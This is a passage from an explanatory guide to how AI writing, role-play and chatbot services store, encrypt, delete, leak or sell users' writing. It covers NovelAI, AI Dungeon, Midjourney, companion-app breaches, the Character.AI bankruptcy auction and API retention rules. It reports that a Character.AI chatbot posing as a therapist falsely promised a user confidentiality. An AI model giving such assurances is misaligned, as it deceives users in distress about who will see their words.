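|---|---|---|---|
| Sudowrite | Writing projects, even after the user stops paying | Not covered in its FAQ | No |
| NovelAI | Encrypted stories, no images | Only the user, once the story is in storage | NovelAI keeps no readable copy to train on |
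| AI Dungeon | Encrypted stories, with the keys on Latitude's server | Nobody at Latitude, by its own rule, without the player's permission | Only if the player opts in |
| DreamGen | Stories and role-plays | Staff, in limited cases | Only if the user opts in |
| Midjourney | Prompts, uploads and creations | Anyone, unless the user has Stealth mode | Yes, and the policy describes no opt-out |

Four of the five platforms have better training policies than the large chatbots, which all train on consumer chats by default. But writing tools may still use or read a novelist's text. Every, which makes the writing tool Spiral, lists training its AI models among its uses of people's information. Dramatica, a story-planning tool, has a training switch, but even when it is off, staff may open users' content for support, security and reliability.

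The companies explain deletion less fully than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Sudowrite promises never to hold anyone's writing "hostage" and lets people open their projects after they cancel, so cancelling leaves their manuscripts on its servers. Novelcrafter, another writing tool, tells users to contact the company to exercise their right to deletion. Midjourney keeps personal data for as long as its stated purposes require, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, and Californians can ask the company to delete theirs.

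### Stories that the company cannot read in storage

NovelAI encrypts each story in the user's browser before uploading it. tapwavezodiac's *Privacy and Security*, a community guide to the service, describes how this works. When a user logs in, the browser uses the user ID and password to generate a token, which the server uses to identify whose stories to fetch. Logging in also creates an encryption key that opens a keystore, an encrypted file containing a separate key for each story. All decryption happens on the user's device.

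If the novelist saved chapter nine on NovelAI's servers, the company would have an encrypted file and a record that it belonged to her. A hacker who copied the database or a lawyer with a subpoena would get the same. Either could still try to guess her password, so a weak one would remove much of the protection.

This design also makes deletion more dependable, because a deleted story left in an old backup would be unreadable without the key. According to the guide, deleting a NovelAI account requires the user to confirm by email and permanently removes everything in it.

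NovelAI users who forget their password can lose their stories. The company cannot recover them, so resetting the password from the login screen deletes them. Changing the password while logged in is safe because the software re-encrypts the stories. Users can instead store stories only in their browser, but clearing the browser's data then erases them. NovelAI recommends downloading everything regularly.

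A story downloaded in NovelAI's "story" file format includes the history of retries and the author's background notes. A friend who received chapter nine in that format could also get versions the novelist had rejected, and her notes might contain facts about her brother. She could avoid this by exporting plain text. NovelAI does not store images on its servers, but an image that a user saves with the site's own save button contains the prompt. Anyone who receives the file can read the prompt with NovelAI's inspection tool.

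She would still have to trust NovelAI's software, because the encryption runs in a web page that the company supplies each time she opens the site. A changed page could send her password or text elsewhere.

### Why the model needs readable text

Platforms that encrypt stored text still have to decrypt it before the model can use it, because the model predicts each word from patterns in the preceding text and encryption destroys those patterns. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for everyday use with a large model.

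Each time the novelist asks NovelAI to continue chapter nine, her browser sends the parts of the story the model needs. NovelAI runs its own models on machines from CoreWeave, a cloud company, so the text is readable there while the model works. As the novel grows, nearly all of it could pass through those machines in readable form, a few pages at a time.

NovelAI says it neither stores nor logs this text. *You are not being tracked* (ChemicalSkylines, 2022) quoted earlier, slightly looser terms that promised not to log requests "without your explicit consent". A technically skilled user can check whether the browser encrypts a story before saving it, but nobody outside the company can check what happens on the server.

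Neowin's *AI fantasy chatbots leak explicit user data, including child sexual abuse messages* reports that the security firm UpGuard found role-play prompts exposed on the open web. Some operators had misconfigured llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models. Only some of the exposed servers were leaking data, and the prompts did not include names or other identifying details. Encrypted storage would not have prevented this, because the prompts leaked from the software that runs the model.

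Heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports that two companion apps from Hong Kong, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, left open the system that passed messages between users and their AI partners. Until 19 September 2025, anyone with the link could read the messages and see users' photos, IP addresses and device identifiers. About 400,000 people used the apps. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that over 600,000 pictures and videos were exposed.

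### Keys on the company's server

AI Dungeon encrypts stories too, but its developer, Latitude, keeps the keys. Latitude said in 2023 that thousands of players would have permanently lost their stories if the keys had been stored on their devices, and that keeping the keys on its servers makes it easier to offer phone apps and let people play on several devices. It also argued that storing keys on players' devices would add only "minimal" security, since the model needs plain text either way.

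The point about lost passwords is good, because many writers would rather risk a leak than lose a novel. The claim about minimal security is weaker, because a breach of a server that handles live requests exposes what people are writing at the time, while a breach of a stored archive exposes everything they have written for years. Most of the large leaks from creative and companion apps have involved stored archives.

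AI Dungeon tells players that stories are private by default and that "even Latitude staff cannot see them". Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the server holding keys that can decrypt every story. According to another, more carefully worded help page, staff read a player's input only with permission, to provide support, or when the player sends feedback through the "Improve the AI" button and includes the current prompt. This is a rule about staff conduct that the company could change, though technical limits may also support it.

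DreamGen says that nobody "routinely" reads private role-plays, but that people may review them in limited cases, such as when a user submits one for publication.

### AI Dungeon in 2021

Such a rule can change quickly, as Latitude's history shows. In early 2021, the company learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, according to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. Latitude reported the problem to OpenAI, which supplied all of its models at the time. OpenAI changed its content policy to ban such stories, and Latitude agreed with the ban.

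They had more trouble with how to enforce it. Latitude could adopt OpenAI's filters, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games, or write its own very quickly. It wrote its own because it feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

The rushed filter flagged many harmless stories, and software banned some players by mistake. Staff also began reading players' stories, which Latitude says OpenAI's policy required. Latitude did not clearly tell players what was happening or why. Players objected that the staff reviews invaded their privacy, and Latitude ended them in August 2021.

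Latitude banned some players for forbidden content that the AI had added to their stories. The company had trained its version of the model on material it had not screened properly, and community members found unsafe content in that material. Latitude removed the content and trained a new model, then discovered that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data.

This is Latitude's account, and the company puts much of the blame on OpenAI. But it also admits to wrongful bans, poor communication and reading stories that players thought were private, and it had no obvious reason to invent any of that. Players probably gave little thought to who made the game's model, yet a change in the model maker's policy led strangers to read their stories.

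Latitude has since changed its main supplier and says that no human moderates unpublished stories. It also redesigned the filter. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, the software now generates several replies to each input, so it can show another if one breaks the rules. Players face no penalty for private play, so there is much less reason for anyone to read their stories.

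An older AI Dungeon help page describes an opt-in plan to publish a research dataset from players' sessions, mainly to study how people edit the model's replies and ask for new ones. Players could turn the setting off at any time, but Latitude, the game's developer, probably couldn't recall copies that researchers had already downloaded.

### Galleries that are public unless the user pays

Midjourney describes itself as an "open-by-default community", and any image or video a user creates can appear on its public Explore page. This includes images made through Midjourney's bot on the chat service Discord, even in private servers or direct messages. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warns that other users can also make variations of these images. If the novelist made a portrait of her main character and later deleted it, a stranger's variation would probably remain.

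Midjourney's Stealth mode, available only on the Pro and Mega plans, hides a user's creations from other users of the site. The images are still subject to Midjourney's content rules, so the mode does not keep them private from the company. Images made in a shared Discord channel also remain visible to everyone there.

Turning on Stealth mode does not hide older pictures. According to DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, the user has to mark those as private one by one or in batches. The novelist would do best to turn on Stealth mode before making her first sketch. She would lose the feature if she cancelled the more expensive plan.

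A public gallery lets beginners learn a lot from what other people make. But few people would expect a picture from a direct message to appear in one, and charging extra for privacy leaves users on cheaper plans without it.

Midjourney itself collects prompts, uploaded photos, documents and messages. ConductAtlas lists machine learning, marketing and advertising among the uses of that data. According to Terms.Law, people who use Midjourney through Discord leave data with both companies.

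### What leaked from creative and companion apps

Several breaches have shown what less careful services kept. Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" site, advertised "absolute privacy", encrypted communication and easy account deletion, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024). In September 2024, a hacker stole its database, which contained 1.9 million email addresses alongside prompts for generating images, many of them highly sexual, according to *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public register of breaches.

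404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reported that many of the addresses appeared to be personal accounts with people's real names. The hacker called the site "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together". The advertisement's claim of encrypted communication may have been accurate, because encrypting messages on their way to a server does not protect them once they are stored in a readable database. The reports do not establish whether the data included accounts that users had deleted.

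The Register's *GenAI website goes dark after explicit fakes exposed* (2025) reported that the image generator GenNomis left 93,485 images in a storage folder with no password. The security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found the folder in March 2025. It also contained logs of users' prompts, with links to the images each prompt had produced. Some images appeared to show the sexual abuse of children, although the site's rules banned such content and threatened to close the accounts of people who made it. Fowler could not tell whether users had ever been able to see those images, but the site had kept them either way.

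In December, *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025) reported a similar discovery at another image tool, where anyone could access 1,099,985 files.

Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator, exposed nearly two million images and videos in November 2025, according to Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025). Users could create personas and chat with them, much as on Character.AI. The files included pictures of ordinary women, some with their names, workplaces or universities. Some came from a face-swapping feature that Secret Desires had removed earlier that year without deleting what people had made with it. The files became inaccessible about an hour after 404 Media contacted the company.

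The largest of these leaks came from an ordinary chat app. Chat & Ask AI, which claims more than 50 million users, lets people talk to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A researcher called Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. The database held each user's complete chat history, with timestamps. Any deletion rules the model makers had would not have protected these messages, because the app kept its own copy.

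The cause was a well-known mistake in setting up Firebase, Google's service for running apps. The app's maker fixed it within hours, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026), but Harry found the same mistake in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned. He may not have chosen them at random, so it is probably less common among apps in general, but it is clearly not confined to adult sites.

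In April 2026, somebody posted the database of MyLovely.AI, another "AI girlfriend" service, on a dark web forum. It held data on 106,362 registered users and 113,000 explicit prompts, nearly 70,000 of them linked to individual user IDs, according to Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026). Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* records a breach at a similar site that exposed 144,000 email addresses, along with prompts and links to the resulting pictures.

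These cases show that a privacy promise on a home page is a poor guide to what a company stores, but they are not evidence that Sudowrite or Midjourney is equally careless. In most of these cases, the harm depended on the company having stored prompts with information that identified the user.

### What writers have to lose

A novelist with an unpublished book cares about when and how it first appears. Sudowrite and NovelAI both say they claim no rights over what people write. That settles who owns the text, but a leaked draft could still circulate, and a character portrait in a public gallery could still reveal the ending.

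Explicit fiction carries a more personal risk. Readers of a novel know that a character is speaking, but a database of prompts may show only an email address and a sentence, which makes a line written for a violent or obsessive character look like the user's own wish. There were reports of extortion attempts after the Muah.AI breach, though it was unclear whether the blackmailers had matched people to real prompts or just had their addresses.

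For that kind of writing, Malwarebytes advises against logging in with a Google, Facebook or Microsoft account or using one's regular email address. A separate address is free and would have removed the most direct link to users' identities in the Muah.AI data, but it would not help someone whose story identified them.

Writing about real people also puts those people at risk. The novelist's brother has no account with any of these services, so he cannot delete the text himself and will probably never learn which companies have a version of his trial. The women in the Secret Desires files were in a similar position. The brother might have a legal right to ask a company to erase what it holds about him, but the company would first have to find the text. NovelAI could not find it because it cannot read the stories it stores, so he would have to ask his sister to delete it.

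## The sale of user chats in the Character.AI bankruptcy

When a role-play app's company runs out of money, its users' stored chats can be sold with the business. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in the United States on 12 October 2026. Seven weeks later, it auctioned the app with its users' conversations.

Character.AI lets people create characters with their own personalities, talk to them, and publish them for others to use. According to Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), at least seven families have sued the company over suicides or mental health harms they blame on its chatbots, and the lawsuits hastened its financial decline.

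Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US process that lets a business deal with its debts under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to find a buyer to keep the platform running and would wind it down if it couldn't. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a plan to "sell, license or dispose of" all or nearly all of its assets. These included its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

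Disney made the first bid, $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The licence did not include the app, the brand or the chats, so the privacy dispute was mostly about who would get the rest.

The rest included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Character.AI had only about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so millions of those accounts were probably dormant. The company's records link each chat to the user's profile and IP address and, for users it had flagged, to risk scores.

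### What Character.AI told its users

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, raised the issue first. On 14 October, 39 of them and the attorney general of Washington, D.C. told the court they had serious concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices. They wanted any sale to protect children and consumers, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

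On 27 October, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, argued that the court could not approve a sale of customer data without appointing a privacy ombudsman. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the objection at length. The table combines those quotations with a line from the privacy policy that the states cited in November.

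| Source of the statement | Wording | What a user might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot posing as a therapist | "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." | Nobody else will ever see the chat |
| Privacy policy, on selling data | "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" | The company will not take money for the chat |
| Privacy policy, on business transfers | The company "may disclose certain information" during a merger, a sale of company assets or an acquisition | A buyer of the company may get the chat |

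Testers from two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, got the first statement from a chatbot. It was not company policy. A model playing a therapist tends to write what a therapist would say, including promises of confidentiality. But the company chose to let chatbots play therapists, and a user in distress could easily have believed the promise.

The promise not to sell users' data is compatible with the transfer clause if "sell" means trading in the data during normal business and the clause covers a sale of the business itself. But someone who read only the promise would hardly expect their chats to be auctioned. OpenAI's policies contain a similar promise and transfer clause.

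### When a bankrupt company may sell personal data

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the dispute depends on section 363(b)(1) of the US Bankruptcy Code. The court looks at the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy. If that policy did not prohibit passing personally identifiable information to unaffiliated companies, the section adds no restriction. If it did, the company can sell the information only in a way that is consistent with the policy, or with the court's approval after the appointment of an ombudsman, public notice and a hearing. To approve a sale that departs from the policy, the judge must also find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

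A company that promised never to share user data therefore faces more restrictions on selling chats in bankruptcy than one whose privacy policy reserved a broad right to transfer data.

Character.AI argued that its policy permitted the transfer, so the law did not require an ombudsman, although it was willing to accept one "under appropriate circumstances". It also said it did not have enough cash for a much longer process. Delay could have hurt some users, because they would lose their characters and chat histories if the platform closed, though others might have preferred that to a sale.

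The Trustee called the transfer clause "ambiguous" because it allows the company to "disclose" personal information but does not mention transferring or selling it. Disclosing could mean letting a bidder inspect records during negotiations. The company probably has the better reading, since the clause also covers the closing of a sale, when a buyer would normally take over the records. But the company wrote the clause and could have used the word "transfer".

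The Trustee also objected that the company had updated its policy on 1 July 2026, apparently while looking for a buyer. Since the court looks at the policy on the filing date, a company heading for bankruptcy could loosen its policy just beforehand. A version from August 2025 already had a similar transfer clause, so Character.AI probably did not add the clause in July. The Trustee wanted the company to account for its earlier versions and for how it told users about changes.

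The law may also protect users' contact details better than their chats. The Code's definition of personally identifiable information lists names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers that people provide to obtain a service. Role-play text fits that definition less easily, though users may care about it far more. The Trustee therefore asked for a review that also covered health data, minors' data and anything "users would reasonably expect to be private".

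### The privacy ombudsman

The states adopted the Trustee's objection in full on 29 October. At a hearing the next day, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. He later ordered the appointment, and on 18 November the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The order does not show that he rejected the company's reading of its policy, since the company had said it might agree to an ombudsman anyway.

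A consumer privacy ombudsman independently advises the bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect consumers' privacy and how to reduce any loss of privacy. The ombudsman can recommend conditions, but only the judge can impose them. In this case the ombudsman, Thomson, has to report before any assets are sold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). She had 19 days between her appointment and the start of the sale hearing, which is little time to examine a platform with millions of users.

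### The $10 million bid

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder for everything outside Disney's licence. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities.

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that the two companies signed on 16 November. Character.AI made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these would lapse when the sale closed. The buyer committed to no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards. The contract also required a court order that would:

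- let the chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties";
- free the buyer from liability for users' interactions with the app before the sale;
- impose no duties on the buyer that it had not accepted.

Buyers in bankruptcy sales often want protection from claims about the seller's past conduct, and would probably pay much less without it. The lack of future duties is harder to justify, because the buyer would store the chats and decide how to use them.

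In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. They argued that the buyer could resell the data and would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that nothing would "stop the buyer from doing whatever it wants", according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The states wanted the judge to reject the terms and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale.

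In October, Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to a change. The contract was written later, and its terms suggest the opposite. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, was quoted in the center's *AI Weekly* calling bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". That is slightly overstated, because the judge can still attach conditions and the states argue that privacy laws continue to apply.

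The company had tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Judge Shannon approved the opening bid only on the condition that the company name the backer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the choice of opening bidder, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Withdrawing those objections did not mean they endorsed the sale.

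### The auction result

Smirks and Pangs won the auction. Character.AI announced the result on 2 December and valued the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International reported that the cash part was $24.7 million (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, 2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if the deal with Smirks and Pangs falls through.

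As of 5 December, the sale still needed the judge's approval. The hearing is due on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to close the sale around 31 December.

The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs will keep the app running and users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The difference matters because an app has to store old conversations to let people continue them. But a company that runs an app can also sell data, and the promise to maintain Character.AI's privacy standards appears in a press release, which would be much harder to enforce than a condition in the court's order.

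The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18 users. This meets one of the states' main demands, though probably not completely, because a child who gave an adult's date of birth may still count as an adult. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025, which gave teenagers a reason to lie about their age.

The AI models are also part of the sale. Character.AI trains models on users' interactions, according to its documentation, so models trained on children's chats could go to the buyer even if the chats do not. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data. Jones supports this and cites a 2022 case in which the diet company WW International and its Kurbo app had to destroy children's data and any models built with it. Character.AI told the buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from, so the court might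 be able to identify which models to exclude. But excluding them would lower the platform's value and could put the sale at risk.

### Whether deleting now keeps a chat out of the sale

Suppose the novelist spent a few weeks rehearsing chapter nine with a Character.AI version of her prosecutor. The states' count of 21 million covers only American accounts, but the sale covers the whole platform, so it would probably include her Edinburgh account.

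When it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI told users they could still delete their accounts or export their data through the app or website. The novelist should do both before the sale closes, while the company that made the promises still controls her chats. She should export first because she may not be able to recover anything after deletion.

Deletion keeps a chat out of the sale only if Character.AI clears it from its systems before the handover. The company's December announcement gives no deadline for clearing deleted chats. If this took 30 days, as it can at OpenAI and Anthropic, a chat that a user deleted on 5 December could still be on Character.AI's servers on 31 December. Whether the deletion went through would then depend on the buyer, but deleting late is still better than leaving the account as it is.

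Some copies of a user's chats might survive even if she deletes them promptly. Character.AI faces lawsuits and state investigations, so it may have to preserve certain chats as evidence. Any model already trained on her conversations would go to the buyer unchanged.

After the sale, the novelist could still ask the new owner to delete her chats. The November contract did not require the owner to agree, but British data protection law gives her a separate right to request erasure. Enforcing that right against a newly formed American company could be slow.

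## Using a model through another company's app or API

A writing app that runs on another company's model may pass a user's chapter through three or four companies, and users usually see the name of only one. Character.AI's users, by contrast, knew which company had their chats.

### Why a promise binds only the company that made it

When the novelist asks the writing app for a colder ending to chapter nine, the app adds its own instructions to her text and sends everything over an API to a host, the company that runs the model. If the developer uses a router, the request goes there first, and the router chooses the host. The new ending comes back by the same route. Each company in the chain can read the chapter while handling it and could save a copy. The model maker may never receive the chapter unless it is also the host.

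A privacy statement covers what one company does, so "We do not store your prompts" can be true of an app while the company hosting the model keeps those prompts for a month. RouterChat (2026), a chat app for Apple devices, is fairly open about this in its policy. It keeps conversations on the user's device or in their iCloud account, but it sends requests through OpenRouter, and the companies that run the models may keep or use the prompts and attachments. Duck.ai also saves recent chats on the user's device by default, according to DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service*. Storing history this way is an advantage because an app company with no archive of chats cannot leak one, as Chat & Ask AI did, but it does not determine what the companies running the models keep.

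An app's company can also sign contracts that forbid its hosts from keeping prompts or training on them, and then promise its users the same. The novelist could hold the company to that promise. She normally could not enforce the company's contract with the host, because she is not a party to it, and she would be unlikely to notice if the host broke it.

The name of a model doesn't reliably show which company receives the text. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, says it never sends prompts for the models it runs to the companies that created them. It contrasts this with DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek's rules on retention and training apply. An app that advertises a DeepSeek model could be using either service. Similarly, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that Amazon does not share the prompts it retains with the makers of the models on Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

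Knowing which cloud company an app uses for Claude may not be enough to identify the firm that processes the text. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor on its own API, on Claude Platform on AWS, and in Microsoft's Foundry. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, and the processor differs accordingly. If an app company says it uses "Claude through Amazon", the processor could therefore be either Anthropic or Amazon.

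Google Cloud requires customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to let Google share their prompts and replies with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic, however, says that data it requires Google to retain stays within Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic examines the data there, but the safer assumption is that both companies can see it.

### What the API keeps by default

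OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on what paying API customers send unless the customer agrees. They differ in how long they keep it and in how much privacy users give up for free access. The table is based on the developer pages of OpenAI and Anthropic, and on Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and *Additional usage policies*.

| API | Training by default | How long the company keeps an ordinary prompt |
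|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | Up to 30 days, for abuse monitoring |
| Anthropic | No | Up to 30 days |
| Google, paid | No | 55 days, for abuse monitoring |
| Google, free | Yes, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | 55 days for abuse monitoring, with no stated limit for product improvement |

OpenAI may keep its logs longer if the law requires it or doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic makes the same exceptions for flagged text and feedback as on its consumer plans.

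Anthropic's pages are inconsistent about how long it keeps ordinary prompts. Its help page for business customers gives 30 days, but its developer documentation states that it does not retain conversations by default, except for its most capable models. Anthropic has kept prompts to those models for 30 days on every platform since June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The help page may be out of date, or 30 days may be an upper limit that Anthropic rarely reaches. It is safer to assume 30 days until Anthropic resolves the inconsistency.

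Google also sells its models through its cloud business, under different rules. For most models, Google Cloud logs a prompt only if its software detects suspicious activity, and may then keep it for up to 90 days. Customers with a separate master agreement are exempt by default. For the most capable Claude and OpenAI models, Google Cloud logs every prompt and reply for up to 30 days. The 90-day rule probably affects far fewer novelists than the 55-day one.

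### Features that store more

The default retention periods apply to a simple request, in which the app sends text and gets a reply. Many apps use API features that store data, and users cannot see which ones the developer has chosen.

OpenAI's Responses API, one way for developers to request text, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. OpenAI's Conversations feature and its vector stores, which are searchable collections of documents, keep their contents until the developer deletes them. OpenAI then takes another 30 days to remove deleted vector stores. If a novelist's writing app puts her whole manuscript in a vector store so that the model can look up earlier chapters, the manuscript stays with OpenAI until the developer deletes it, perhaps long after she has cancelled her subscription.

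Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the developer deletes them or they expire. It keeps batches, which are large sets of requests processed together, for 29 days. When an app lets Gemini search the web, Google stores the prompt, its context and the output for 30 days, and the developer cannot turn this off. Google's Interactions API stores conversations by default. Its Live API can keep the state of a spoken conversation for up to 24 hours so that a user who loses the connection can resume.

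Developers can also keep their own copies on the model maker's servers. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, requests made through its main text-generation method now go into the developer's logs by default if the developer created the project on or after 26 October 2026 and has turned on billing. Developers need such logs to find out why an app gave a bad answer. The logs last up to 55 days, which the developer can shorten to seven. The developer can also copy them into a dataset, which has no set expiry date, and can share that dataset with Google for training.

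Caches matter much less because they are short-lived. When an app sends the same text with every request, such as a chapter, the host can save part of its calculations and reuse them, which makes the next reply faster and cheaper. OpenAI says this data expires within 24 hours, and Google gives the same limit for its automatic cache.

### Free tiers and discounts

When a developer uses Google's free quota outside Europe, Google may use the prompts and replies to improve its products and machine learning. Human reviewers may also read them after Google has disconnected them from the account. Google tells developers not to send anything sensitive or personal. Developers testing an idea with their own text can follow that advice, but their apps' users don't see it.

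In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Google applies the paid tier's data rules to free use as well. It also requires developers to use the paid tier if they offer an app to people there. The novelist in Edinburgh should therefore have this protection if the developer follows the rules. If she moved to New York, the same app could lawfully use the free tier.

Paying developers do not always get the stricter terms. Those who join Google's Contributor Tier get up to 50% off certain models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and in return Google may use the data as it does on the free tier. They must confirm that they have the necessary permissions to contribute the data. The developer gets the discount, but most of the text may come from users who have never heard of the offer. An app's privacy policy should disclose the arrangement, and users could reasonably ask about it.

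### OpenRouter

OpenRouter, the best-known router, gives developers one API for hundreds of models. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) announced that it had agreed to join the payments company Stripe and said its commitments would not change. At the time, it handled more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day and counted over 10 million developers and companies as users. If the sale goes ahead, it should put fewer chats at risk than Character.AI's, because OpenRouter stores little text by default.

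According to its December 2026 documentation, OpenRouter keeps prompts and replies only if the customer opts in or an exception applies. Customers can opt in through two settings. Private logging lets them review past prompts and replies when fixing problems, and OpenRouter says it does not use that data. The other setting lets OpenRouter use prompts and replies to improve its product, in return for a 1% discount. A developer who spends $1,000 a month on models would save $10 by sharing users' text this way.

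OpenRouter may keep content flagged as child sexual abuse material for human review and reporting, an exception customers cannot avoid. Its documentation provides for screening every request for such material. The company may also keep prompts sent to certain hosts to prevent abuse, but customers can exclude those hosts in their privacy settings. For every request, it stores metadata such as the length of the prompt and reply and how long the reply took. It also sorts a small sample of prompts by topic for its public rankings, without linking the result to an account unless the customer has opted in to letting OpenRouter use their prompts. Under a policy change that ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in September, OpenRouter keeps customers' stored files until they delete them or close their account.

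The hosts' own rules matter more to the novelist. OpenRouter lets customers refuse hosts that may train on their data, but there are separate settings for paid and free models, so a developer who changes one could leave the other on. Neither setting affects what OpenRouter itself does with prompts. It sorts hosts' policies into three tiers:

- Hosts with zero data retention (ZDR) do not routinely store prompts or replies after processing them.
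- Safety Retention hosts may keep prompts and replies to prevent abuse, but do not train on them.
- The remaining hosts keep data for a period that OpenRouter lists, and may train on it if OpenRouter marks them as doing so.

OpenRouter says that hosts in its "Safety Retention" tier may store any request, not only those flagged as suspicious. The tier also includes Google's models on Google's cloud service, where Google keeps only flagged prompts. Customers can restrict their requests to zero data retention (ZDR) hosts, but on an ordinary account this still allows Safety Retention hosts until the customer also chooses "ZDR only". An earlier version of OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defined a ZDR host more strictly, as one that "will not store your data for any period of time".

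If OpenRouter cannot establish a host's policy, it errs on the side of privacy by assuming that the host both keeps data and trains on it. Its privacy settings do not cover most plugins, such as web search tools, which may send text to other companies with their own rules. OpenRouter also doesn't consider how long a host keeps data when choosing one, unless the customer asks for zero data retention (ZDR).

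In the September 2026 text of its privacy policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *No Control Over LLM Handling of Inputs*, OpenRouter wrote that it does "not control, and [is] not responsible for" what models do with users' text, including in training. This is partly a statement of fact, since a router cannot inspect another firm's servers. OpenRouter still negotiates stricter terms with some hosts and blocks routes that do not match a customer's settings, but those settings depend on what the hosts tell it.

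In November 2026, outside researchers found that some hosts were not following their policies. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services over several months. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake Amazon login keys for an empty account, so the researchers could tell which prompt a key came from if somebody tried it. According to Dragos, at least three providers had suffered breaches.

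According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company responded by dropping three hosts, withdrawing zero-data-retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one host's version of one model), and notifying customers who might be affected. Some of the 125 lost their status only as a precaution. The findings did not show a breach of OpenRouter itself. By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three hosts. The method is good at catching leaks because someone must have seen a key to use it. It would miss a host that stored every prompt against its own policy but kept them secure.

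### One chapter and two hosts

Suppose the novelist's writing app uses OpenRouter to reach an open model, which any host can download and run. The two hosts in this example are invented, but their retention periods are the ones OpenAI and Google use for their own APIs.

On 1 March she sends chapter nine, and OpenRouter passes it to Host A, which keeps prompts for 30 days. On 3 March she asks for another version. Host A is overloaded, so OpenRouter switches to Host B, which keeps prompts for 55 days. The app sends the whole chapter again because the model needs it. On 10 March she deletes the chapter from the app. The company that runs the app promises to clear deleted work within 30 days.

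| Company | What it has | Day by which the copy should be gone |
|---|---|---|
| Writing app | The chapter and both new endings | 9 April |
| OpenRouter | The length and timing of each request, without the text | No stated end |
| Host A | The chapter and one ending | 31 March |
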